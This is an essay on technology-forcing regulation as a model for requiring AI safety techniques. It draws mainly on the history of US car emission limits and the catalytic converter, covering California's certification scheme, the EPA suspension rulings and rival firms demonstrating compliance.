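# Technology-forcing regulation and AI safety: requiring protection before it is cheap

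## What technology-forcing regulation is, and the alternative of waiting

Technology-forcing regulation requires firms to meet a standard that they cannot meet with existing technology, or cannot meet at an acceptable cost. The government sets a deadline some years ahead and relies on it to spur development of the technology. The historian Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American case. The usual alternative is technology-following regulation, in which the government waits until someone has shown that a compliant technology works at reasonable cost before making it compulsory.

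A government can wait to impose a safety requirement until compliance is cheap, or impose it earlier in the hope that the requirement itself will lower compliance costs. Compliance cost here means what a firm spends, or gives up in product performance, to meet a requirement. The better choice depends on why those costs fall. If they fall through research that would have happened anyway, a government that waits gets the same protection for less money, but harm continues in the meantime. If they stay high because no firm gains anything by lowering them, the government could wait indefinitely. The technology may also become harder to change during the wait. Johnson cites a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980: nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and by the time the need is plain, change has become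 slow and expensive. She thinks he overstated the second part, since carmakers rebuilt the car quite thoroughly after the 1970s.

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a model's many numerical parameters until it performs well on a wide range of tasks. Some of the resulting abilities can do damage, for instance by helping a user break into computer networks. A safety technique is any method that makes an AI system less likely to cause serious harm. Developers apply some techniques during training, for example by rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests. They apply others to the finished model: filters on inputs and outputs, security against theft of the parameters, limits on what the model may do without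 a person's approval, and tests for dangerous abilities before release.

These techniques use computing power, time and staff, and they make AI systems less useful. A second model that screens every request and answer occupies chips that could serve customers or train the next system. An extra six weeks of testing gives competitors that much time to catch up or move ahead, and engineers who build safeguards have less time to build features. Lost usefulness is harder to express in money. A filter strict enough to block help with a pathogen will also block some biologists' ordinary questions, and an AI agent that must ask permission before each important step takes longer to finish. Carmakers faced similar tradeoffs. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of the catalytic converter written for the US Department of Transportation, describes how conventional emission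 controls increasingly hurt fuel economy and performance as the limits tightened.

### Forms of standard

Writers differ on how far beyond current practice a rule must go to count as forcing. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, count a standard only if existing technology cannot meet it and it is imposed to make producers bear costs that their products would otherwise put on other people. The UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) gives the milder example of a refrigerator efficiency requirement set slightly beyond present-day technology and taking effect later. A wider definition that also includes requirements firms could meet only at unacceptable cost is more useful. A device can work in a laboratory for years before any factory can make it cheaply by the million, and much of the argument over a forcing rule concerns that gap.

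Forcing and following describe when a requirement arrives, but regulators also choose what it prescribes. A performance standard sets the result and lets the firm choose the method, while a technology standard prescribes a method or device. In the IPCC's example, a technology standard would tell a power plant which method of capturing carbon dioxide to install, while a performance standard would cap the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. Forcing rules tend to be performance standards because a regulator who does not yet know what will work can hardly prescribe it. However, a performance standard that only one device can meet is in effect a technology standard. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, report that US presidents have repeatedly told agencies to prefer performance standards, but that agencies often choose technology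 standards even where performance standards would probably work better.

In 1976, the US Supreme Court upheld the Clean Air Act in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*. As Johnson recounts, the Court held that states could set infeasible limits where they needed them to reach the national standards for outdoor air. A power company had objected that a state could shut its plant for breaching a limit that no feasible commercial technology could satisfy.

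### The parts of a forcing rule

A forcing rule needs a target, a test, a deadline and a penalty, and it usually has a provision for suspension. MECA, the trade association of companies that make emission controls, notes in *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* that Congress wrote the emission limits, the deadlines and an enforcement programme into the 1970 Act. California's exhaust programme of the 1960s was a technology-following scheme, but it had clear versions of all five parts.

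The state's health department announced the target in December 1959, limiting exhaust gas to 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. Cars without controls emitted an estimated 1,375 parts per million and 3.8 percent, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline on the car-history site Ate Up With Motor. The limits required cuts of about 80 and 60 percent. The legislature had asked for limits compatible with public health, so the department based them on the harm from pollution rather than on what any device could achieve.

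The test determines whether a firm has met the target. California first measured exhaust over a cycle of eleven driving modes that the carmakers' trade association had developed, then switched to a seven-mode cycle in January 1964. The test should also cover durability, because a device that passes when new but fails a year later achieves little. The 1970 federal limits therefore had to hold for 50,000 miles.

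In California, the penalty was that buyers could not register most new cars without a certified device. A suspension is a legal delay of the deadline for firms that show they cannot comply despite good-faith effort. The 1970 Act allowed a suspension of one year. California's nearest equivalent was an exemption for vehicles for which a device was "not available", which the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board (1965) granted to certain 1966 models after hearings. If firms can get such relief just by saying that compliance is impossible, the rule becomes technology-following, whatever its wording. But if relief is never available, a firm that tries in good faith and fails may have to close a factory.

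Unlike a forcing rule, California's rule set no date for compliance. The compliance period would begin only when the state found that suitable devices existed.

### California waits, 1953 to 1964

Los Angeles County at first waited to regulate car emissions, on its lawyer's advice. In October 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a member of the county's governing board, asked the lawyer, Harold Kennedy, whether the county could require emission controls on cars. Kennedy answered, as Ate Up With Motor quotes him, that such a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" without a satisfactory device on the market. Hahn spent the following years writing to the heads of the car companies and receiving progress reports. In April 1958 a General Motors vice president told him that "the solution cannot be ordered by legislation."

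There were real engineering reasons for caution. Dexter describes a 1957 paper in which an industry research group judged catalytic converters, devices that turn pollutants into harmless gases inside the exhaust system, the most promising way to cut hydrocarbons. But the group also listed problems with noise, warm-up, heat and size. Lead from petrol also poisoned the catalysts, and the group thought developing a lead-resistant catalyst was more practical than trying to remove the lead from the exhaust.

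The state then created the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to certify devices, and the law delayed mandatory exhaust controls on new cars until one year after certification. Dexter attributes this rule to a 1963 statute and says it depended on systems being practical and available at reasonable cost. *Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, cites the session laws of 1960 and says the certification of two devices triggered the rule. The earlier date for the trigger is almost certainly right, because suppliers were already applying for certificates in 1961.

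Competition between two devices would hold down the price, but the state's Attorney General thought the main purpose of requiring two was to encourage research, at a time when some 44 devices were in development. According to Kennedy and Weekes, critics replied that many more children would have been crippled if the Salk polio vaccine had had to wait for a competing vaccine.

A supplier of converters had no market until the state certified its product, after which it could potentially sell to every new car buyer in California through the carmakers. A carmaker that demonstrated a working system helped trigger its own deadline to comply. The applications largely fit these incentives. The Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board's *Resolutions Index* lists applications from four teams of outside suppliers between February and September 1961. Chrysler was the exception. Its engineers had concluded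 by March 1962 that they could meet the limits with leaner fuel mixtures and altered ignition timing, and in May 1963 the company began fitting the package to 1,000 cars for California drivers to test. Ate Up With Motor, drawing on internal industry documents, reports that other carmakers complained privately that Chrysler had broken an understanding to adopt and announce pollution controls together.

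By January 1964 the trade association expected the board to approve two devices soon. Its engineering committee resolved that members should "adopt the goal" of delaying compliance until the 1967 model year. An internal memorandum of 9 March included the phrase "holding the line" until then and a prepared answer in case the board approved two catalytic converters, which was that there would be too little engineering time to fit them to 1966 cars. According to Dexter, the companies told the state that month that 1967 was the earliest year they could install exhaust controls. The objection about engineering time may well have been sound for catalysts, but the claim about exhaust controls in general is hard to believe because Chrysler's package was already on the road.

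On 17 June 1964 the board certified four devices. Three were catalytic converters, each from a pair of companies: Universal Oil Products worked with Arvin Industries, W. R. Grace with Norris Thermador, and American Cyanamid with Walker Manufacturing. The fourth was an afterburner, which burns off pollutants with a flame. The board certified the afterburner on weaker evidence than the statutory wording suggests. The staff report on it is in the *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a set of documents that the carmakers put before the Supreme Court when several states sued them. The staff found that the afterburner met the limits, but they had neither adequate evidence that it would last beyond 12,000 miles nor a definite price for the consumer. They recommended approval anyway, with monthly progress reports, and relied on the supplier and the carmakers to solve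 the problems of mass production. So a regulator who waits for proof may still have to approve a device before knowing how well it can be mass-produced.

The carmakers changed their position within two months, telling the board on 12 August that they would equip most 1966 models with their own devices. Ford, General Motors and American Motors applied for certification between September and late October, and the board approved their systems the following July. All three systems used an air pump to burn off pollutants in the exhaust, and changes to the carburettor and ignition. Dexter writes that Chrysler's system cost less than the suppliers' devices and that the other three cost the same as those devices.

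| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Four supplier teams apply for certification |
| March 1964 | Carmakers name model year 1967 as the earliest possible |
| June 1964 | Board certifies the four suppliers' devices, which starts the clock |
| August 1964 | Carmakers promise their own devices for most 1966 models |
| July 1965 | Board approves the Ford, General Motors and American Motors systems |

Defenders of waiting can point out that California never demanded the impossible, that the carmakers' systems cost no more than the ones that triggered the rule, and that the state avoided filling its roads with catalysts that leaded petrol might have ruined. But more than five years passed between the 1960 statute and the first model year it affected, and the industry chose at least part of that delay. A binding obligation triggered by outsiders brought the date forward from 1967 to 1966. The episode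 is weaker evidence that obligations produce inventions. General Motors and Ford engineers had described their air-injection systems at a conference in March 1962, so the 1964 certificates mostly brought into production systems the companies were already developing.

The suppliers gained very little. According to Ate Up With Motor, no carmaker ever put any of the four devices on new cars. The suppliers could also have sold devices for used cars, but the law eventually capped the price of those at $65. In March 1966, Los Angeles County's air pollution chief told a legislative committee that he knew of no company prepared to sell at that price. One supplier, Norris Thermador, had seemed able to, but he said it was reluctant to invest "some millions of dollars" without knowing what the legislature would do next (the *Separate Appendix* reprints his testimony). Under a technology-following rule,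 an inventor has to spend the money before any requirement creates customers. Congress dropped the condition that a device exist first when it wrote the 1970 limits.

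## The 1970 US car emission limits and the catalytic converter

On 31 December 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that no car on sale could meet. Laws of 1965 and 1967 had let the federal government require only what existing technology allowed, much as California had done. The cabinet secretary then in charge testified in 1967 that the state of the art had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand" (quoted by the appeals judge Leventhal, 1973, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging a conspiracy to delay emission controls, and the parties settled.

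From model year 1975, new cars had to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. For nitrogen oxides, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) gives a 90 percent cut from 1971 levels by model year 1976. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and a car had to stay within them for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. Cars without controls emitted about 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams per mile, respectively, according to a table in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a hearing record that reprints a later ruling by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

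The law let the EPA's head, the Administrator, suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if he found that all four of these conditions held:

- a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time;
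- neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information before the agency indicated that the technology was available.

The Academy, which advises the government on science, gave Congress a technical opinion from outside both the industry and the agency. Starting in January 1972, companies could apply for a suspension, and the Administrator then had 60 days to decide. If he granted one, he had to set interim limits at the same time, so the company might still have to reduce its cars' emissions somewhat.

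### The refusal of May 1972

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within weeks. The Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, held hearings in April and refused all five on 12 May.

Ruckelshaus had data on 500 test cars, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and other devices. Only one, Chrysler's car 333, met the 1975 limits, and only when some high readings that the EPA blamed on engine faults were left out. No car had run 50,000 miles. The Academy had reported in January that the necessary technology "is not available at this time", but Ruckelshaus relied on its further statement that the larger manufacturers might still qualify if owners could replace the catalyst, regulators averaged emissions across production cars and suitable fuel was on sale.

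Since no car had passed, the EPA calculated what 1975 cars would probably emit. Its basic formula was:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The deterioration factor represents the change in emissions after 4,000 miles, by which point an engine has stabilised. EPA staff raised the figures to allow for traces of lead in petrol and for differences between hand-built prototypes and production cars. They lowered them on the assumption that each owner would replace the catalyst once. They also lowered the figures for companies that had cut nitrogen oxides further than the 1975 rules required, because the extra cuts had increased the other two pollutants.

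For Chrysler's car 333, the EPA started from 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles and used a factor of 0.67. The formula gives about 0.18 grams at 50,000 miles, less than half the limit. A factor below 1 means a car gets cleaner with age. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would put the same car at about 0.68 grams, well over the limit. However, the two factors may not have treated catalyst replacement in the same way.

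General Motors had done little testing of the platinum-type catalysts that the EPA thought most effective. So EPA staff calculated what General Motors cars without converters would emit if fitted with one made by Engelhard, a precious-metals company. They assumed that the converter would perform as well as it had in tests mainly on Fords.

### The court's ruling on projection and proof

The four American companies sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 10 February 1973. Leventhal, writing for the court, rejected General Motors' argument that technology was "available" only if it existed when a company applied for a suspension. Carmakers needed about two years to tool up for a new model, and their engineers admitted that they could keep improving the technology during that time. The EPA could therefore project from known devices to probable improvements, but could not use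 a "crystal ball".

The court also divided the burden of proof between the companies and the EPA. The companies had to produce test data, and they had submitted all there was. Those data showed that no car had met the limits for 50,000 miles, which met the ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence. For its projection to outweigh those tests, the EPA had to show that its method was reliable. Leventhal found that it had not. The forecast for the whole industry rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. The EPA had given no margin of error, although the Academy put an error of 20 to 30 percent on the companies' data alone.

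This allocation rested on a judgement about which mistake would be worse. The Academy expected a one-year delay to add little pollution, because 1974 cars already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. But if the EPA wrongly refused a suspension, car production might fall sharply, and one senator estimated that about one in seven American jobs depended on it.

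At the hearings, George Allen, an EPA official, had argued against suspending the limits. If nobody could meet them in 1975, the agency could relax them then, but if it suspended them and the technology turned out to work, it could hardly reimpose them. Leventhal answered that a late relaxation would hurt whichever company was ahead. Ford seemed closer to compliance than General Motors, and cleaner cars drove worse at the time. If General Motors failed and the EPA relaxed the limits to accommodate it, Ford would have paid to retool for cars that performed worse than its rival's. Leventhal saw no remedy for this. This is a serious problem for any forcing rule, because companies have less reason to move quickly if they expect the regulator to relax the rule for a firm that falls behind.

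The court was also inclined to agree with the EPA that the industry could comply while offering fewer models and engine types, as long as it could still meet basic demand for new cars. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the agency, but he did not think judges could assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let companies challenge its method before it decided.

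The court gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider instead of granting the one-year suspension itself. It described the suspension as a "safety valve" that would support a firm deadline in 1976.

### Interim limits, the sulfate scare and the 1977 amendments

By the new hearings in March 1973, the technology had improved a good deal. Of six General Motors test cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits at the end and two more nearly did. Ruckelshaus now thought that models accounting for 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass the EPA's tests of pre-production cars.

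Ruckelshaus's main worry had become manufacturing. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had experience making this type in such numbers. Carmakers had an obvious interest in warning about this, but two of their suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, gave similar warnings. Ruckelshaus gave the suppliers' testimony weight because they stood to gain from an early deadline.

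On 11 April he suspended the 1975 limits and introduced catalysts first in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. He set interim limits there that he expected would require a catalyst on every car, and looser national limits that most models could meet without one. In July the EPA also suspended the 1976 nitrogen oxide limit for a year.

Congress then moved the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to model year 1977. In early 1975 the next Administrator, Russell Train, delayed them by another year, citing concern that catalytic converters might emit dangerous quantities of sulfates, which form from sulfur in fuel. Dexter reports that the danger never materialised, but Train could not have known that, and he was about to require the device on nearly every new car.

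According to Lee and colleagues, the 1977 amendments delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0. A national nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 arrived with the 1994 models. The original hydrocarbon limit therefore took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide limit six years late (seven by Dexter's table, which dates the full limit to 1982), and the nitrogen oxide limit eighteen years late.

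| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 national limits | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 (nitrogen oxides 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975 interim limits, national | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1977 to 1979 national limits | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1981 national limits | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
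| 1994 national limits | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

### How the converters work

A petrol engine releases hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide when fuel burns incompletely, and nitrogen oxides when combustion is hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. Hotter, more complete combustion therefore reduces hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but increases nitrogen oxides, which makes it hard to control all three by adjusting the engine.

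The converters on 1975 cars were oxidation catalysts. Hot exhaust passes over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal, where hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Ford put the metal on a ceramic honeycomb, while General Motors used a container of coated pellets. Either design could comply, because the limits were a performance standard. Ruckelshaus wrote in the decision printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works that even a mediocre catalyst could be expected to destroy 80 percent of the carbon monoxide and about half the hydrocarbons passing through it.

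Lead poisons catalysts, so regulators also had to change the fuel. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. Carmakers could not have arranged this themselves, so meeting the emission limits depended on regulating the oil industry too.

An oxidation catalyst does not remove nitrogen oxides. Carmakers limited those by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark. Both methods lower the combustion temperature, but they also hurt fuel economy and performance. The Academy estimated that exhaust recirculation could reduce fuel economy by up to 12 percent.

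The three-way catalyst contains rhodium as well as platinum, and it converts nitrogen oxides along with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. It converts all three efficiently only when the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the excess oxygen in the exhaust sharply reduces the conversion of nitrogen oxides. With more fuel, there is too little oxygen to convert the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide.

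An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture within this narrow window, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that continually corrected the fuel supply. The first sensors, made by the German company Bosch, lasted 15,000 miles and cost $10 to $15 to replace. The first system used about one part rhodium to five parts platinum, but South African mines yielded only about one part to nineteen. Engineers could now regain fuel economy by dropping the delayed spark and, in some cars, exhaust recirculation. After Volvo demonstrated such a car in California in 1976, Ford and General Motors fitted three-way systems to some of their 1978 California models. General Motors planned to use them on all its US cars from 1981.

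### Cost per car

| Stage | Cost per car | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Academy forecast, January 1972 | $214 | Added initial cost over the 1973–74 control system; replacement catalyst extra |
| Academy forecast, February 1973 | $160 | Added cost over the 1973 system, including $57 for the catalyst |
| Oxidation converters, 1975 models | $110 | Increase in sticker price |
| General Motors three-way system, 1978 California models | $165 to $185 | Cost to the company, which raised the price by $100 |
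| Full controls, EPA study of 1990 | $746 | Cost of a 90 percent cut from pre-1970 emissions |
| 1994 limits | $97 | Further cost |

The Academy's cost forecast fell by a quarter in thirteen months, while companies were working towards the deadline. This suggests that meeting the limits may have been getting cheaper, but the forecast was of expected cost, and cars sold in 1975 had to meet looser limits than those the Academy had priced. The later figures use different baselines and include years of inflation, so the table cannot show whether meeting a given limit became cheaper.

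The purchase price also leaves out running costs. Ruckelshaus expected unleaded petrol to save about as much in maintenance as it added to the price of fuel. General Motors told Congress that fuel savings would offset the $150 price of a converter.

### Patents after the 1970 limits

Lee and colleagues used patents to test whether strict limits led to more invention. They searched by patent class and keyword, screened the abstracts for relevance, and found 2,098 successful US patent applications for car emission controls that companies had filed between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. They stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, then rose again in the 1990s, when new limits arrived.

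The researchers then used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for count data, to relate the number of patents to the strictness of the rules, which they measured by the estimated cost of emission equipment on a new car. They used either the cost one year earlier or the average over the previous three years, and estimated a separate effect for each of seven periods. They controlled for the overall number of car patents. One version covered all the patents, and another allowed for lasting differences among the fifteen companies with the most patents.

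With the one-year lag, the coefficient on cost for 1970–73 was 0.061 for all patents and 0.077 for the fifteen companies. The corresponding 1990–93 coefficients were 0.003 and 0.004. All four were statistically significant, and no other period had a significant positive coefficient. The same two periods stood out when the researchers analyzed carmakers and suppliers separately. For six leading American companies, the 1970–73 coefficient fell from 0.040 to 0.025 and became only weakly significant after the researchers controlled for foreign companies' patents. The researchers interpreted this as partial support for the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed regulation can spur enough innovation to offset its cost and make domestic firms more competitive.

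The cost measure is too weak to support much of this. Lee and colleagues assumed that equipment costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972. With a one-year lag, patents from 1971, 1972 and 1973 are therefore all matched to the same cost, and the 1970–73 coefficient depends on how 1970 differed from the next three years. They also held costs constant from 1984 until the 1994 limits, so the 1990–93 coefficient mostly reflects companies filing more patents in those years.

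Cost is also a poor measure of how strict a rule seemed when companies were deciding what to research. Congress announced the 90 percent cuts in 1970, but measured costs jumped only in 1975 and 1981, when new devices reached the market. A strict rule that led to a cheap invention would look lenient if judged by cost. The researchers also suspected that the estimates left out much of the cost of fitting the parts together into a working system.

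The raw patent counts are more persuasive, because they rose after the 1970 Act and again around the 1990 amendments. But the data start in 1970, so they cannot show how much patenting there was before the Act.

### What the mandate caused

Engineers had known since the 1950s that catalysts could clean car exhaust, and California had certified three converters in 1964. The 1970 limits gave carmakers a reason to buy converters and suppliers a reason to make them last 50,000 miles. Without a requirement, a car buyer who chose a converter would have paid its full cost but shared the cleaner air with everyone else in the city.

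Emission limits gave General Motors a reason to use converters even where the limits did not require them. The company put converters on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have met the interim limits without them. According to Dexter, it reportedly planned to use some converters even if Congress froze the limits at their 1974 level. One observer put its investment in converters at about $215 million, and its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American producer's. Because converters cleaned the exhaust, engineers could tune the engines to regain the efficiency they had given up to meet earlier emission limits. If there had been no limits, General Motors could have had efficient engines without paying for converters.

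The case that regulation forced an invention is stronger for the nitrogen oxide limit. Chemists had known for some years that rhodium catalysts could convert nitrogen oxides, but Dexter dates serious work on the complete three-way system to the early 1970s. By then the law required deep cuts, and the necessary electronics were becoming cheap and widely available. As late as 1975, General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs called three-way technology "a theoretical possibility". The limit created demand for the system, but electronics makers had their own reasons to make components cheaper. Dexter thinks that regulators, in turn, kept their timetable partly because a workable three-way system existed.

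The limits also influenced which technologies companies pursued. Congress had expected the 1970 Act to push carmakers towards new kinds of engine, but most of the industry's effort went into converters for its existing engines. Chrysler instead tried a "lean-burn" engine, which used extra air and precise spark timing to reduce hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a catalyst. The engine could not meet the tighter nitrogen oxide limits by itself. Chrysler cut its planned production of lean-burn cars for model year 1976 from 200,000 to 65,000, and some industry observers suspected that regulation had more to do with the decision than technical trouble.

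## Rival firms that showed the limits could be met

Carmakers produced most of the evidence on whether anyone could meet the 1970 limits, and they had run most of the test cars that the EPA considered in 1972. Only they knew how hard their engineers had tried, so the EPA could not easily tell whether a car had failed because the task was impossible or because the company had made little effort. Reporting poor results might win a carmaker another year to comply, while reporting good results made a suspension less likely and gave Congress a reason to keep or tighten the limits.

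A supplier or competitor with different interests can weaken this advantage. A catalyst maker sells nothing to carmakers until they need catalysts, and a carmaker that can comply cheaply may gain if its rivals cannot. Both have a reason to show the regulator a working device, but also to exaggerate how well it works.

### The 1969 antitrust suit

A firm can disprove its rivals' claims that a limit can't be met only if it acts separately from them. In 1955 the four largest American carmakers and some other firms formed a joint committee, under their trade association, to study air pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued, alleging that the carmakers had conspired to delay pollution control devices. The private complaints that Chrysler had broken an understanding to announce controls together are consistent with that allegation. But the suit never went to trial because it ended in a consent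 decree, a settlement approved by a court.

The decree forbade the carmakers to share research on emission controls. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the ban created an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew how far the technology had progressed. The EPA's suspension hearings between 1972 and 1975 provided the missing information to the agency, and to carmakers and suppliers who could no longer get it through joint research.

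### Engelhard's converter

At the hearings of spring 1972, carmakers said the technology for the 1975 limits was not ready for mass production. Engelhard disagreed. According to Dexter, the company said one of its oxidation converters had met the limits for 25,000 miles on the road, and that it saw no reason the device could not last the required 50,000. Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a lubricating oil that left no ash. Both made the catalyst last longer, and Ford said neither would be on sale in 1975.

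Later that year Engelhard announced that a converter had run the full 50,000 miles and still met the limits. Ford repeated its objections and added that the test was invalid because Engelhard had not followed the EPA's driving cycle exactly.

The objection about fuel was serious. Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* describes an earlier Californian test in which an experimental converter lasted only 12,000 miles on leaded petrol. Keith, who led the work at Engelhard, concluded that nobody would pay $150 for a new one that often. The EPA's fuel rule of December 1972 was meant to provide petrol with very little lead, but it still allowed traces.

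Engelhard had shown that a catalyst could survive 50,000 miles in favourable conditions, but not that it would last on the fuel drivers would buy or that a factory could make millions of them. Still, Ford had by then contracted to buy up to 60 percent of its converters for the 1975 to 1977 models from Engelhard. This suggests that Ford thought better of the device than its public comments implied, although it may have had doubts and ordered the converters anyway because it faced a legal deadline.

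Engelhard officials said in testimony prepared for the EPA that Chrysler had replaced the company with Universal Oil Products to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public. Chrysler denied this and said it had changed suppliers for economic reasons. Ruckelshaus suggested that Chrysler might have committed perjury and might not have made a good-faith effort to comply, one of the conditions for a suspension.

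Dexter thinks Engelhard could take the risk because it had no other automotive products for carmakers to boycott and earned good profits elsewhere. It later supplied Ford, General Motors and six foreign carmakers. A supplier that depended on one or two carmakers for most of its sales would have had much more reason to keep quiet.

### Honda's engine

In December 1972 the EPA certified that Honda's four-cylinder stratified-charge engine, which had no catalyst, met the original 1975 limits. This type of engine has a fuel-rich mixture at the top of the cylinder and a leaner one below, so the fuel burns more completely.

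This was better evidence than Engelhard's test, because it came from the EPA's certification of an engine designed for mass production. It also weakened Ford and Chrysler's case when they asked Congress in 1973 to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, since both had bought licences to make the engine.

But the nitrogen oxide limit was due to tighten sharply a year later. Dexter writes that efficient engines like Honda's could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without add-on devices that might have crippled them. Honda had therefore shown only that a carmaker could meet the first deadline.

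Honda had also not shown that the rest of the industry could switch engines in time. In his decision, printed by the Senate Committee on Public Works, Ruckelshaus wrote that nobody at the 1973 hearings had seriously claimed that carmakers could meet demand in 1975 without making about as many conventional engines as before. He expected buyers in California to give an early test to the Honda engine and one from Toyo Kogyo, another Japanese carmaker. He thought the market would push other companies towards the new engines if they proved superior. By 1979, however, only Honda was using its design.

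### Volvo's three-way system

In 1976 Congress was debating whether to postpone the 1978 limits, which were by then the original limits for 1976, until 1985. It was also considering dropping the control of nitrogen oxides altogether. On 2 June the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, published results from four Volvos with three-way catalysts, oxygen sensors and fuel injection. Their average emissions, adjusted for 50,000 miles of deterioration, were well below the limits that American carmakers were calling impossible:

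| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo average | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Original 1976 limits | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |

The cars also averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, more than the dirtier Volvos sold in the rest of the country. This contradicted the complaint that cleaner cars had to use more fuel.

Ford's chief of car engineering called the board's statement "half a press release", and the industry raised technical objections. California's test procedure was less strict than the EPA's. The oxygen sensor lasted only 15,000 miles, and if the EPA classed it as major equipment, federal rules would require it to last 50,000. If carmakers used the same ratio of rhodium to platinum as Volvo's catalyst, they would soon exhaust the rhodium supply. Critics also doubted that the system would work well on a six-cylinder engine, since Volvo's had only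 four cylinders. They said it needed fuel injection, which cost $150 more than a carburettor.

Most of these objections concerned making the system for every American car, and the Volvo test could not resolve them, though later work resolved some. Ford and General Motors replaced the fuel injection with an electronically controlled carburettor from a supplier, Holley. General Motors' Buick division adapted the system to a six-cylinder engine, but it first had to redesign part of a different carburettor and planned to make only about 200 in the 1978 model year. The EPA apparently decided that the sensor was not a major component, so carmakers avoided that problem through a ruling rather than a better sensor. The board said that a catalyst using the two metals in their natural proportions would work, but General Motors was still trying to reach that ratio in 1978.

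The board recommended that Congress replace the 1978 deadline with a gradual schedule, limiting nitrogen oxides to 2.0 grams in 1978, 1.5 in 1979 and 1980, and 0.4 in 1981. The schedule Congress passed in 1977 fell between this proposal and what the industry wanted. Dexter thinks it quite possible that the limits would have been much weaker without the foreign carmakers. That seems plausible given the timing, but we can't know what Congress would have done without the Volvo results.

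Volvo had itself applied for a suspension in 1972. In 1976, rising Swedish wages and a stronger krona were making its cars expensive in the United States, and it hoped better technology would protect its sales there. It planned to sell 10,000 of the new cars in their first year. Ford and General Motors had the money to develop the same system but less reason to introduce it first.

### Models of holding back and moving ahead

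Economists have modelled why firms might hold back research and why they might show it off. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied a technology-forcing rule that the regulator can later change. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises Yao's finding that the industry will invest too little in research if the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could achieve. The regulator would keep or tighten the standard if the research went well and relax it if the research went poorly.

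This result depends on the industry choosing its research jointly, which is close to what the Justice Department alleged in 1969. Yao's model has no rival firm that could gain by choosing differently.

In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard and the firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator sees what they have achieved and can revise the standard before the firms compete for customers. A firm's research may therefore lead to a stricter standard, which hurts the firm by raising its own costs (the ratchet effect) but helps it by raising its rivals' costs.

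The second effect can outweigh the first, as a market with two sellers of the same product shows. Suppose each chooses how much to produce, the price is 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing without the rule. If the rule raises their unit costs to c₁ and c₂, the first firm earns:

profit of firm 1 = (1 − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9

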